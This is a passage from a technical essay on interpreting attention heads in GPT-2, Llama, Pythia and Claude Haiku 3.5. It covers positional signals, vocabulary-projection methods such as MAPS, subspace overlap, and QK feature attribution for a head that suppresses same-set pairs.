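This can restore differences that block averaging removes. Suppose one coordinate of the averaged position embeddings is 0 for positions 1 to 10 and 10 for positions 11 to 20. Positions 11, 12 and 13 have identical embeddings, but averaging the coordinate from position 1 up to each of them gives 10/11, 20/12 and 30/13, or about 0.91, 1.67 and 2.31. A later head can use these values to tell the three positions apart.

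The tokens themselves provide a similar signal. If a head copies perpendicular vectors of equal length, the averages at positions i and j, with j the earlier one, have a cosine similarity of

√(j / i)

The average at position 100 therefore has a similarity of 0.995 with the average at position 99, 0.95 with the one at position 90 and 0.71 with the one at position 50. GPT-2's first layer has heads that could compute such averages. According to *Positional kernels of attention heads*, L0H5 has a nearly uniform positional pattern, and other heads have patterns that decay slowly with distance.

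Later work supported this explanation. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy, 2025) found that in models without position embeddings, vectors at nearby positions are more similar than vectors at distant ones, even before training. *Behind RoPE* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proved that in a simplified transformer with no learned weights or position embeddings, second-layer scores rise steadily as the key gets closer to the query. The pattern was stronger in a trained model with 1.5 billion parameters. The mask also affects models with rotary position embeddings, including Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and Qwen3. It makes their scores depend on more than the distance between two tokens, so one token score table per distance is not enough to describe the scores in their later layers.

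### From nearby tokens to exactly the previous one

A score that rises towards the current position is highest at the current token. To select the previous token instead, a head must also lower the current token's score. In several heads in layers 1 to 3 of GPT-2 small, including L2H2 and L3H3, scores rise towards the most recent tokens but dip at the current one, because these heads give low scores to keys that match the current token. The causal mask removes all later tokens, so the previous token has the highest score.

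The penalty on matching tokens also explains why the head has trouble finding the previous token when the same token occurs twice in a row, since the penalty then lowers the previous token's score as well. L4H11 makes the same error, even though its scores are raised at the previous token rather than lowered at the current one. This suggests that L4H11 combines the outputs of the earlier, less precise heads.

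Two interventions support this account. Preventing every fifth position from attending to its predecessor in layers 0 to 3 disrupts L4H11's pattern, even with the position embeddings intact. This shows that the head relies on information that earlier attention moves between neighbouring positions. But it doesn't show that the information begins as an even average, because this intervention also disables L2H2 and L3H3 at those positions.

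The other intervention separates the stages better. Running the model on a single token repeated 1,024 times and subtracting the mean over all positions isolates the position information in the residual stream at a given layer. This information again forms a spiral, but a different one from the original embeddings. Averaging it in blocks of ten just before L2H2 badly damages that head's pattern, while averaging it just before L4H11 has little effect. L2H2 therefore uses fine position information that earlier layers have added, and L4H11 mostly uses something else, presumably the output of L2H2 and similar heads.

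The early layers add position information other than averages over earlier tokens. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* found that four heads in layer 1, together with L2H7, write the current position's embedding back into the residual stream, each in its own set of directions. After block averaging, simple copies would be as coarse as the embeddings themselves, so they can't by themselves explain L4H11's precision. But they make it harder to tell which vectors represent position in the later layers.

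### Why a token score table would miss L4H11's mechanism

An ideal previous-token head would ignore which tokens it compares, so every row of its token score table would be constant. A real table for L4H11 would have some variation. If " New" happened to score high for " York", a reader might mistake L4H11 for a head that joins names, although it attends to the preceding token in nearly any phrase. A table computed from the original position embeddings would also fail to explain the head, because the head works without their fine detail.

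A table might be more useful if its vectors represented the outputs of earlier heads. For L10H7, McDougall and colleagues built queries from the name movers' outputs, and one could do the same for L4H11 with the outputs of L2H2 and L3H3. If L4H11 compares a copy of the previous token with the token at each position, the table's diagonal should stand out. But the head would also need some information about position, because an earlier occurrence of the previous token would match equally well.

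### Checking the input before reading a table

For any head after layer 0, it is safer to find out what its input contains before choosing vectors for a table. One can mean-ablate each earlier component and see whether the head's attention changes. The query and key sides need separate tests, since L10H7 reads a prediction on one side and mainly a token's identity on the other. For L1H5, such ablations pointed to the token embeddings and MLP0. For L4H11, they would have to include the attention heads of layers 1 to 3. For a head of Claude Haiku 3.5 discussed later, they would have to include an earlier head that writes the information this head reads.

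As with L1H5, ablating one component at a time can miss an input that several components supply. This can easily happen with L4H11's output. When GPT-2 is repeating " ninja turtle pirate" and reaches " ninja", it normally predicts " turtle" with 99 per cent confidence. Redirecting L4H11's attention so that " pirate" appears to follow " ninja" and doubling the head's output together make " pirate" the most likely next word, at 65 per cent. Without the doubling, the prediction hardly changes, probably because other previous-token heads still supply the correct order. These heads therefore need to be ablated as a group.

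## Reading many heads at once by projecting weights onto the vocabulary

Each head discussed so far needed its own study. Llama-3.1 70B has 5,120 heads, so several groups have looked for a procedure that characterises all of a model's heads in the same way. Most of these procedures extend the token score table and the OV table from the first layer to every layer, then select a few entries for a person or another model to read. The results depend heavily on how those entries are selected.

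### Listing the strongest pairs

Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, multiplied both of a head's matrices by GPT-2's embedding table on each side:

W_E W_QK W_Eᵀ  and  W_E W_OV W_Eᵀ

The first product is the token score table. The second is the OV table, because GPT-2's unembedding matrix is the transpose of W_E. For some of the 384 heads of GPT-2 medium, they printed the 50 token pairs with the highest entries. The OV list for L16H6 pairs "India" with "Mumbai" and "Scotland" with "Ireland". The OV list for L19H13 pairs the first letter of a word with its last piece, such as " G" with "vernment". The token score list for L17H6 pairs " legal" with " sentencing".

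In layer 0, the first table needs no special justification. For later layers, Dar and colleagues start from the logit lens, which turns a vector x at any layer into vocabulary scores, x W_Eᵀ. A matrix R for which W_Eᵀ R is the identity converts the scores back. Then

x_i W_QK x_jᵀ = (x_i W_Eᵀ) (R W_QK Rᵀ) (x_j W_Eᵀ)ᵀ

The matrix in the middle has one entry for each pair of tokens. The equation holds for any two vectors in the residual stream, even if the scores x W_Eᵀ are meaningless. We can read the matrix as a description of the head only if we assume that all layers represent information in the same space as the vocabulary. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, identifies this assumption as the main limitation of vocabulary projection.

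Dar and colleagues also replace R with W_E because people read only the top of a list. W_E is not an exact inverse, so the equation does not hold for the resulting table. When Dar and colleagues kept only the 1,000 largest vocabulary scores of random vectors, products computed with W_E scored 0.83 on their measure of agreement with the true products, compared with 0.10 for the standard exact inverse. The exact inverse did better when they kept many more scores.

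Their best evidence for a shared space comes from BERT models trained from different random starting points. After projection onto the vocabulary, the weights in each layer of one model tended to match those in the same layer of the other. Without projection, the matches looked random. Projection makes the models comparable because its result doesn't depend on the arbitrary choice of coordinates, just as head 9's scores don't change when its embedding space rotates. This suggests that the projected weights contain something that training reproduces, but it doesn't show that the 50 highest entries describe what a head does.

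The projection also leaves out biases and LayerNorm. Dar and colleagues justify omitting LayerNorm by arguing that normalising changes a vector's length but not its direction. That is true of dividing by the standard deviation, but not of multiplying by LayerNorm's learned weights. Kamoda and colleagues folded those weights into the head's matrices, and the same step would work here.

### Why the strongest pairs look meaningful

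Fifty pairs are a tiny sample of 2.5 billion, and a made-up head shows how misleading they can be. Suppose that the scores in its table follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with no pattern that anyone could recognise. Suppose also that each token has five related tokens, and that the head adds 3 to the score of every related pair. There are about 251,000 such pairs, one in 10,000. With Q(t) for the share of a standard normal distribution that lies above t, the number of entries above t is about

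2.5 × 10⁹ × Q(t) + 251,000 × Q(t − 3)

At t = 6.5, the first term is 0.1 and the second is 58, so the 50 highest pairs would almost certainly all be related. A reader would conclude from them that the head connects related words. The head does favour related words, but relatedness accounts for only 0.09 per cent of the variance in the table and explains little of what the head does with any given token. In a typical row, about 68 unrelated tokens score above 3, the average score of a related token, and only one or two of the ten highest-scoring tokens are related.

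The lengths of the vectors can also distort the list. Without the bonus for related pairs, if one token's embedding were twice as long as the others, every score in its row would double, and about 49 of the 50 highest entries would come from that row. The list would look coherent because those entries share a token, but they would describe the head's response to only one of 50,257 tokens. A long output vector has the same effect on a column.

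Some of the published lists are concentrated in this way. In GPT-2 medium's L19H4, nearly all 50 pairs combine a British spelling, such as " realise" or " colour", with " Whilst". Such consistent spellings are unlikely to be an accident, but the list covers little more than one column of the table. The token score list for L0H9 of the same model contains only pairs of numbers, such as "59" and "27". The table's inputs are valid because this is a first-layer head, but the list still doesn't show how the head treats words.

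Dar and colleagues chose the heads to display by hand, and for some lists they removed pairs of identical tokens or kept only tokens that occur in a set of film reviews. The lists are examples of what projection can reveal, but estimating how many heads have a recognisable function requires a rule that applies to every head.

### Testing every head for the same relations

Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, proposed such a rule, called MAPS. It uses only the OV table,

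M = W_E W_OV W_U

with processed embeddings in place of W_E for heads after the first layer. To test a head for a relation such as country to capital, MAPS takes these steps:

1. Collect pairs that express the relation, such as "France" and "Paris", and keep those in which both words are single tokens.
2. For each pair, find the row of M for the first word and check whether the second word is among its k highest entries.
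3. Take the share of pairs that pass as the head's score for the relation.
4. If the score is at least 15 per cent, label the head as implementing the relation.

For most relations, k is 10, or 25 in the Llama models, whose larger vocabulary has more ways to write the same word. Running the test on −M finds heads that suppress the second word.

GPT-2's vocabulary leaves 43 pairs for country to capital, so a head needs seven correct capitals to get the label. A random token has a 1 in 5,000 chance of being among the ten highest of 50,257, so seven correct capitals are very strong evidence that the head has something to do with capitals. But a head with this label may mainly do something else. In the made-up head above, a related token has a 28 per cent chance of reaching the top ten in its row, so the head would pass a test for relatedness even though more than eight of those ten tokens are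 unrelated.

Elhelo and Geva tested 20 relations in six models, from GPT-2 xl to Llama-3.1 70B. The relations cover factual knowledge, grammar, translation, and simple operations such as copying. In GPT-2 xl, 250 of the 1,200 heads received at least one label, and 38 per cent of the labelled heads had labels from more than one category. Elhelo and Geva also replaced the heads' matrices with random ones of the same average size and spread, to check that the labels didn't merely reflect similarities between embeddings. Five random matrices passed in GPT-2 xl and none in the other models.

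The random matrices are a weaker check for relations that have few possible answers. For noun to pronoun, the second word is always one of a few, such as "she" or "they". A trained head that promotes " they" whatever it attends to could pass without connecting nouns to their pronouns. For country to capital, a head that always promotes the same word would get at most one capital right. Shuffling the second words among the pairs and scoring the head again would distinguish a head that connects nouns to their pronouns from one that promotes the same pronoun every time.

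### Checks against the running model

Elhelo and Geva then compared these scores with the heads' outputs on real inputs. They gave each model prompts such as "This is a document about England" and recorded which tokens each head promoted at the last word. In one version, they forced the head to attend only to that word. In that version, the correlation across heads in Llama-3.1 8B between the scores from the weights and the scores from the prompts was 0.95 for copying names and 0.85 for country to capital, but only 0.44 for matching a job to its workplace. This supports using processed embeddings in later layers, at least for the first two relations, because the vector each head received had passed through all the earlier layers.

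With normal attention, some correlations fell sharply. The correlation for a word's last letter fell from 0.67 to 0.36, and the one for copying in Pythia 6.9B fell from 0.88 to 0.45.

The causal test removed heads in order of their score for a relation and measured the model's accuracy on questions that require it. For comparison, Elhelo and Geva removed equally many random heads. These are some of the results:

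| Model and relation | Intact | Highest-scoring heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B, country to capital | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 |
| Pythia 12B, copying | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1 70B, country to capital | 0.84 | 0.29 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.1 70B, noun to pronoun | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, English to Spanish | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

The first row is impressive, particularly because accuracy on two other tasks stayed at about 0.9. But Elhelo and Geva removed 75 heads, and only 31 heads in that model reach the 15 per cent threshold for capitals. The test shows that the group includes heads the model needs, but not that each labelled head contributes. In the last two rows, removing the heads did no harm. Other heads or the MLPs may do the same work, or the labels may be wrong, and the experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

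MAPS works only with pairs of single tokens, which excludes many names. Elhelo and Geva therefore repeated the comparison with first words that span several tokens, using the scores they had computed from single tokens. In 53 of 64 combinations of model, relation and attention setting, the correlation fell by at most 0.05, if at all. Some of these correlations were already low, such as the one for the last letter in Pythia 12B, which went from 0.11 to 0.09. The others probably persisted because early layers join the pieces of a name before a later head reads the last piece. The second word still has to be a single token, and M can't express an operation on positions or on idioms.

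### What the OV table leaves out

M doesn't contain W_QK, so it can't show where a head attends. Two heads with the same OV matrix would have the same M even if one always attended to the previous token and the other to names.

M correctly gives what GPT-2 small's L8H11 writes about a name, but not when the head will write it. According to M, the head promotes the attended name for 88 per cent of the names tested. It did so for 23 per cent in the prompt about a document and for 92 per cent in a prompt that lists names and repeats each one. In *Patterns and Messages*, McCormick looked at the same head in the sentence "The baseball player hit a home run". What the head would copy from "hit" was closest to names with the same initial, such as "Hernandez" and "Hoffman", but no word in the sentence attended to "hit".

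MAPS also recovers only half of copy suppression. It labels both of GPT-2 small's known name-suppressing heads, including L10H7, as suppressing names. But McDougall and colleagues found that L10H7 attends to words the model is about to predict, and nothing in M suggests this.

Elhelo and Geva acknowledge this limit and suggest adapting MAPS to W_QK. That would be difficult because both sides of the token score table are internal vectors, so it is less clear what to project them onto. For L10H7, the right choice was an output vector on one side and a processed embedding on the other. In the OV table, one side is the model's output, so W_U is a natural choice for that side, at least in late layers. Even for OV tables, though, the choice is partly trial and error. Elhelo and Geva applied the first MLP to the embeddings in five models but left it out for Llama-3.1 70B because the results were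 better without it.

McCormick tried reading both halves of GPT-2 small's heads from the vocabulary. For each attended word, McCormick computed the vector W_QK x_jᵀ, which a looking position must resemble to give that word a high score, and listed the nearest tokens. In the first layer, the lists for "home" mostly agree with the hand catalogue. Heads 1, 5 and 10 return forms of "home", while head 0 returns baseball terms. Head 9 returns only very common or very rare tokens, which McCormick filters out as uninformative, so this method misses the preference for related words that the hand study clearly described in that head. This is possibly because the list compares looking tokens for a fixed attended word, while attention compares attended words for a fixed looking token.

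In later layers, McCormick seldom found a head for which the two lists and the attention pattern all made sense together. For "baseball" in L9H8, the content the head would copy was readable and its attention looked meaningful, but the list for the attention side was unreadable. The head may respond to information that no set of words expresses, so an unreadable list is poor evidence that a head has no rule for where it attends.

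### Asking a language model to describe a head

A fixed list of relations misses whatever nobody thought to include. For this reason MAPS has a second part, which looks for a head's strongest effects without specifying them in advance. Elhelo and Geva criticise Dar and colleagues' lists for the two weaknesses described above, namely that long embeddings dominate them and that the pairs may come from very few tokens. Instead of the highest entries in M, they first select the tokens t whose embedding e_t the head amplifies most:

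σ_t = |e_t W_OV| / |e_t|

Dividing by the embedding's length removes the advantage of long vectors on the input side. For the 30 tokens with the highest σ, GPT-4o is given the five highest entries in each token's row and asked to describe the pattern or report that there is none.

The two selection methods choose almost entirely different pairs. For heads in GPT-2 xl, an average of 1 per cent of the pairs on either list appeared on both. At that rate, two lists of 150 pairs each would share about three. Which pairs count as a head's strongest therefore depends on how one measures strength.

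GPT-4o described a pattern for 62 per cent of the 2,224 heads in GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B. The share was 60 to 96 per cent in the middle and upper layers, and 20 to 60 per cent in the early and last layers. For example, Pythia's L16H11 maps "week" to "month", "month" to "year" and "years" to "decade", and L22H13 maps "periodontal" to "dental" and "retinal" to "eye".

Five graduate students checked the descriptions for 272 randomly chosen heads and agreed with GPT-4o about whether there was a pattern in 80 per cent of cases. In 87 per cent of the disagreements, or about 17 per cent of the sample, GPT-4o had described a pattern that the students could not see. If GPT-4o described a pattern for 62 per cent of the sample, as it did overall, the students saw no pattern for more than a quarter of the heads it described. Where the students saw a pattern, GPT-4o nearly always found one too, and they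 rated fewer than 2 per cent of its descriptions as poor.

But the students saw the same 30 tokens as GPT-4o, so they could judge only whether a description fitted the list. Those tokens are 0.06 per cent of GPT-2's vocabulary, chosen because the head acts on them most strongly. One could test a description by using it to predict the head's output for ordinary tokens outside the list. Running the same pipeline on the random matrices would also show how often GPT-4o finds a pattern in a head that has learned nothing.

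### Comparing heads by their directions

Some later work uses singular value decomposition to choose which directions of a head's OV matrix to read. The decomposition pairs each input direction with an output direction. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) converts such directions into token lists for particular heads, including L10H7, and *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) applies the decomposition to CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Elhelo and Geva object to an earlier version of this approach because it doesn't connect a head's inputs to its outputs.

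Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) include attention in the analysis again in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*. In their account, a head passes information between two tokens only if the tokens lie along a matching pair of singular directions of W_QK and the attended token also lies along an input direction of W_OV. They interpret these directions using the model's internal vectors at the layer being studied, so they need not assume that the layer shares the vocabulary's space. They report that words with specific meanings, such as "Newton", have larger components along the OV input directions than vague words do, and so pass on more of their content. The method requires running the model on text. It also keeps the requirement that the directions be perpendicular, which the model's own features may not meet. The feature-learning methods discussed later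 drop this requirement.

One can also compare heads without naming anything. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, note that each of a head's four weight matrices in GPT-2 small reads from or writes to a 64-dimensional subspace of the 768-dimensional residual stream. They measure the overlap of two such subspaces by

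PK = Σ_k cos² θ_k

where θ_1 to θ_64 are the angles between the subspaces, taken from the best-aligned pair of directions to the worst. Identical subspaces score 64 and perpendicular ones 0. Random subspaces score 64²/768, or 5.3, on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.11 by their formula. Yamagiwa and colleagues warn against treating this as a strict significance test, because even the pairings of real weights that come closest to random vary more than the formula predicts.

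Some known connections between heads showed up as large overlaps. For example, the output of L4H11, the previous-token head, overlaps strongly with the key weights of induction heads. The measure also led to the discovery that L4H7 reads from directions that many earlier heads write to, and writes to directions that many later heads read from. Yamagiwa and colleagues guessed that L4H7 relays information within each token position, then ran the model and found that it attends mostly to the current token. They leave open whether this relay adds anything, since the residual stream already carries the same information forward.

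They also listed the vocabulary tokens closest to each head's output subspace, after subtracting the average output vector and setting all lengths to 1. These steps remove the distortion from long vectors, but the lists still didn't show what the heads do. For example, L10H6 copies names when the main name movers are disabled, but many of the top words on its list are political. Yamagiwa and colleagues measured which tokens the heads promote in ordinary web text to see whether such lists predict behaviour, but they found no meaningful interpretation of the results. They suggest that most passages are unrelated to a head's top tokens, and that carefully designed inputs might work better.

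Heads that behave similarly don't always use similar subspaces either. Yamagiwa and colleagues found that heads with the same known role tend to have overlapping weights of the same type, but *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) found that the heads behind previous-token behaviour in its model use separate subspaces in their OV circuits. So heads that attend to the same place can copy different information from it, and a catalogue based on OV weights would list them as unrelated. Cataloguing heads by attention is also difficult, because even L1H1 in that model gives only about 60 per cent of its attention to the previous token.

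## A head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that attends to what does not belong

Lists of a head's strongest token pairs are less useful in the middle layers of a large model, where attention scores depend on much more than the tokens. Luger and colleagues met this problem in Claude Haiku 3.5, a commercial model released by Anthropic in 2024. One of its middle-layer heads attends mainly between places, people and sports teams, but tends to avoid pairs that belong together. They confirmed this tendency on test sentences and traced it to the head's queries and keys, but the tendency explains only part of what the head does in ordinary text.

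The HeadVis tool collects passages in which a head attends strongly and lists the tokens the head attends from and to most. Users can also type in new sentences or calculate which features contributed to a particular attention score.

### From a list of places to a rule

Both of this head's token lists are mostly places, but the passages were harder to interpret. In one, the head attended from "Ivory", the start of "Ivory Coast", to "a" in "we've had a real laugh". In another, it attended from "Knicks" to "Kidd" but not from "Nets" to "Kidd". The basketball player Jason Kidd is best known for playing for the Nets, so the head was evidently not linking teams to their own players.

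Luger and colleagues then wrote sentences with one item that belonged with the query token and one that didn't. The head attended from "Madrid" to "Messi" rather than "Modrić", although only Modrić played for Real Madrid. It attended from "Europe" to "Zambia", the only country in the list outside Europe. They called this same-set suppression.

A systematic test used 185 generated sentences, each of which lists five cities and then states that all five are in a certain country. Four of the cities are in that country and one is foreign. In about 181 of the sentences (98 per cent), the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the other four. A head that attended most to one of the five cities at random would pick the foreign one in about 37 sentences.

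This percentage measures how consistent the preference is, not how strong it is. If the foreign city always scored just 0.1 above each of the country's own cities, the head would pass every time, but the foreign city would get only 22 per cent of the attention shared among the five cities. With a difference of 3, it would get 83 per cent.

The sentences also don't show exactly what the head responds to. Suppose a sentence lists Lyon, Nice, Osaka, Lille and Paris as cities in France. Osaka doesn't match France, but it also stands out from the other cities. An earlier layer might mark it as the odd one out, and the head might attend to that mark without comparing anything with France. Ending the list with "Japan" instead would distinguish these explanations, because a head that compares each city with the country should then attend to the French cities.

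### What the queries and keys add

A second measurement makes the odd-one-out explanation less likely. Luger and colleagues computed the head's query for each country in a phrase such as "The country France", and its key for each city in a sentence such as "The city Lyon is well known". Neither text contains a list for a city to stand out from. They subtracted the average query across countries and the average key across cities, then calculated cosine similarities.

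| Pair | Vectors compared | Mean cosine |
|---|---|---|
| A country and its own cities | Residual stream | +0.17 |
| A country and its own cities | Query and key | −0.47 |
| A country and cities elsewhere | Query and key | +0.01 |

In the residual stream, a country's representation is somewhat similar to those of its own cities. The head's query and key weights reverse this relation, so a country's query points away from the keys of its own cities.

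Subtracting the averages is important here. With q for a country's query, k for a city's key, and bars for averages,

(q − q̄) · (k − k̄) = q · k − q · k̄ − q̄ · k + q̄ · k̄

The right side is the score adjusted for row and column averages, as suggested earlier for head 9 of GPT-2 small. For the Haiku head, the negative value remains after the adjustment, so it must depend on which country and city are paired rather than on a general tendency to attend to certain cities.

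The +0.01 for cities in other countries is partly a result of subtracting the average. The subtraction makes the countries' queries sum to zero, so any one city's dot products with them also sum to zero. If there were 50 countries with queries of similar length, and a city had a cosine of −0.47 with its own country, its cosines with the other 49 would have to average about +0.01. The individual values for foreign pairs also lie near zero, which is more informative because it suggests that the head treats all foreign cities much alike.

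The foreign city therefore gets more attention than the country's own cities because their scores are low, not because the head selects for mismatches. The subtraction also removes any general tendency to attend to places, so we can't tell from these cosines why the head attends to a foreign city rather than to an ordinary word such as "are".

As with head 9's curve, a change of coordinates could alter the −0.47 figure, but not the sign of any dot product between a query and a key. The finding that a country's query has a negative dot product with the keys of its own cities is therefore more reliable than the exact size of the effect.

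This evidence is stronger than a token score table in two ways. First, the vectors come from the running model at the head's own layer. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) explains that token embeddings work as simple features only in very early layers, and output vectors only in very late ones, so neither is a natural input for a head in a middle layer. Second, Luger and colleagues tested their rule on new sentences, where it could have failed, whereas a label based on a table's highest entries is usually checked only against the entries that suggested it.

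Comparing this head with others on countries and cities would strengthen the evidence by showing whether a cosine of −0.47 is unusual. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) made a similar comparison while examining how Claude Haiku 3.5 decides when to start a new line in fixed-width text. The paper describes a head whose query and key weights match the number of characters so far with a slightly larger line width, and plots the result beside that of a random head in the same layer.

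### Splitting a score into pairs of features

To explain single cases such as "Ivory" and "a", Luger and colleagues used a method that Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, call QK attribution. It starts from a dictionary of features that a separate network has learned from the model's internal vectors. The dictionary for Claude Haiku 3.5 has 10 million features, of which only a few are active at any one token. The vector at position i is then approximately a sum of active features:

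x_i = Σ_m a_m f_m + b + r_i

Here f_m is the direction of feature m, a_m is how active it is, b is a constant vector, and r_i is the part that the dictionary fails to reproduce. Because the attention score is bilinear, it splits into one term for each pair of features:

x_i W_QK x_jᵀ = Σ_m Σ_n a_m a′_n (f_m W_QK f_nᵀ) + terms that contain b or r

where a′_n is the activity of feature n at position j. The method lists the terms by size, after treating LayerNorm's scale as fixed. The bracket depends only on the model's weights and the dictionary, while the activities depend on the text, as *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) explains in deriving a similar formula. The brackets form a score table with features in place of tokens. For 10 million features, this table would have 100 trillion entries, so in practice one calculates only the entries for features that are active in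 a given passage.

At "gleam", a head that matches rhymes attends to the line break after "dream". The largest term pairs a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. A table of token scores would miss this because it would give every line break the same score, whatever word came before it.

Kamath and colleagues tested whether such terms affect the model's predictions. In a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". Some of the heads involved match on a feature for the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers reduced this feature in those heads' keys, without changing what the heads copy, the model predicted generic aunts' names instead. They had to intervene on 3 to 10 per cent of the model's heads, probably because later heads compensate when others stop attending.

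The method explains a score, but attention also depends on the scores of all the other positions, and Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find the terms that keep a head from attending elsewhere. Important steps can also be in the unexplained part r. In a multiple-choice question, for example, this kept them from fully tracing how the model recognises the correct answer.

### Why "Ivory" attends to "a"

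The passage containing "Ivory" describes a trip to Zambia and mentions only one other country, Ivory Coast. According to the attribution, the largest contribution to the score came from an Ivory Coast feature at "Ivory" and a Zambian feature at "a".

Luger and colleagues then looked for the source of the Zambian feature. The only word related to Zambia before "a" was "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian charity. They found an earlier head that attends from "a" to "chikumbuso" and writes the Zambian features that the later head reads in its key. Induction heads also rely on an earlier head to write the information they read in their keys.

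To test the role of the country, they replaced "Ivory Coast" with other names and measured the attention to "a":

| Name in the passage | Attention to "a" |
|---|---|
| Ivory Coast | 0.87 |
| Zambia | 0.08 |
| Lusaka, the capital of Zambia | 0.10 |
| 51 other African countries | 0.27 (median) |

Only part of the drop from 0.87 to 0.08 is specific to Zambia, because attention also drops for most other countries. To compare the changes on the scale of attention scores, we can convert each weight w to ln(w / (1 − w)), which is how far the score for "a" lies above or below the combined scores of all other positions. This gives 1.9 for Ivory Coast, −1.0 for the median country and −2.4 for Zambia. On this scale, the median country's drop is about two thirds of Zambia's, so only about a third is specific to Zambia. Luger and colleagues noticed the passage because of its unusual attention, so it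 isn't surprising that most replacements gave lower values.

The remaining third still supports the rule, because Zambia and Lusaka are different words for related places and both produced much lower attention than the median country. The key at "a" must therefore contain some information about Zambia, as the attribution indicated.

The positive contribution from the Ivory Coast and Zambian features might seem to conflict with the near-zero cosine for foreign cities. But attribution doesn't subtract averages, so it includes any general attraction between places. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a head adds 1 to the score of any two place features and subtracts 3 if both refer to the same country:

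| Query feature | Key feature | Both are places | Same country | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ivory Coast | Zambia | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Zambia | Zambia | +1 | −3 | −2 |

The attribution for the first row would show a positive link between Ivory Coast and Zambia, although the head does not respond specifically to that pair. Only a comparison with other countries shows that the head specifically suppresses matching pairs, so the replacement experiment was needed even after attribution had identified the features.

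All the replacements changed the query, so they didn't test the claim that the Zambian feature came from "chikumbuso". One could test this by preventing the earlier head from attending from "a" to "chikumbuso". If the account is right, "Ivory" should then attend less to "a".

No token score table could show why the head attends to this particular "a", because the reason is another word earlier in the passage.

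### How much of the head the rule explains

When Luger and colleagues returned to ordinary text to check the rule, many examples didn't fit it. Some had nothing to do with places. In others, the head attended between places in the same region, with no odd one out. Many examples were hard to classify as fitting the rule or not. The researchers concluded that same-set suppression is only part of what the head does, even with places.

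This is consistent with the 98 per cent result. The test sentences show what the head does when a text contains a country, four of its cities and a foreign one, but not how often such a comparison is the reason for the head's attention in ordinary text. Estimating that would require taking a random sample of the head's attention, labelling whether each case fits the rule, and weighting each case by the strength of the attention.

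It may be normal for a rule to cover only part of a head's behaviour. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) classified the attention of all 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B on ordinary text, excluding attention sinks. For the median head, the most common operation accounted for less than a quarter of the remaining attention. That figure depends on how finely one divides attention into operations, but it suggests that a single label will usually leave out much of what a head does.

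Luger and colleagues found a much clearer mixture of behaviours in the line-width head, which also joins the pieces of years and of long words. When they plotted the head's queries, keys and outputs along the directions of greatest variation, the three behaviours formed separate clusters. Such a plot can only suggest hypotheses, because behaviours may differ in directions that don't affect the scores. In this case the clusters matched the attention patterns, and the three behaviours covered most of the examples.

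Luger and colleagues' first description of how the head handles years was too broad. The model's tokenizer splits every year from 1000 to 1999 into "1" and three digits. In single examples, attribution paired a feature for the three digits with a feature for "1", which suggested a rule for all these years. But when the researchers varied the year in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only from 1000 to 1986. Neither the attention patterns nor the attributions had revealed this limit. The rule for countries and cities could have similar gaps, since an attribution shows which features interacted in one passage but not how far the pattern extends.

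The behaviour that gave the head its name can also fail. Gurnee and colleagues found that "@@", a marker used in records of code changes, can distract heads that normally attend from one line break to the previous one, so that they attend to the marker instead. Inserting "@@" into ordinary prose disrupted the model's prediction of the next line break.

The answer-selection head has the opposite problem, because its behaviours look different but may be the same. Kamath and colleagues found it in multiple-choice questions, where it matches a feature for being about to answer with a feature for the correct answer, then copies that answer's letter. None of its strongest examples in ordinary text was a multiple-choice question. The attention patterns gave only a vague idea of what it was doing, and its queries, keys and outputs formed one continuous cloud.

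Attribution suggested a common pattern across tasks. When the model judged a text's sentiment, and in a dialogue between two speakers, the head also matched content that the model had marked as relevant with a signal that the model was about to produce such content. The features differed each time, but some that are nearly perpendicular in the residual stream became similar once the head's key weights had transformed them. In the line-width head, by contrast, the features most closely linked to a year feature all concerned years.

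Luger and colleagues' best guess is that answer selection is part of a single broader behaviour, but they aren't fully convinced because they have checked only a few examples and have no description precise enough to test on the rest. The similarity of the transformed features also depends partly on the choice of coordinates. Yao and colleagues' measure for keys would avoid this problem.

A head can combine unrelated behaviours that later components can still distinguish, because its output can vary in many directions. A single MLP neuron always writes along the same direction, so later components need other neurons to distinguish its meanings.

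One behaviour can also involve several heads. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* split the weights of a four-layer model into small components, many of which extend across heads. Removing one component of the query weights greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head in its layer that had strongly attended to them. The same component also helps heads attend to punctuation, by interacting with a different component of the key weights. Luger and colleagues suspect that large models spread some behaviours over several heads, making each head hard to interpret alone, but they have no confirmed example. If same-set suppression were such a case, studying one head more closely would not fully explain it.

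### Other heads that respond to mismatches

Kamath and colleagues had already found heads in the same model that attend more strongly when two things don't match. They asked the model whether a banana is yellow or red. Some heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the colour was right. Others, which they called discordance heads, did so when it was wrong. In the discordance heads, features for "red" and "banana" raised the attention score, while features for "yellow" and "banana" lowered it.

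They then changed the queries of both kinds of head in the sentence about a yellow banana, weakening a feature for yellow and adding one for red. The discordance heads attended more to "banana", the other heads attended less to it, and the model's answer changed from "Yes" to "No". This is more direct evidence about the heads' role than we have for the place head, because it connects the mismatch to the model's answer. The same heads also distinguished correct from incorrect sums.

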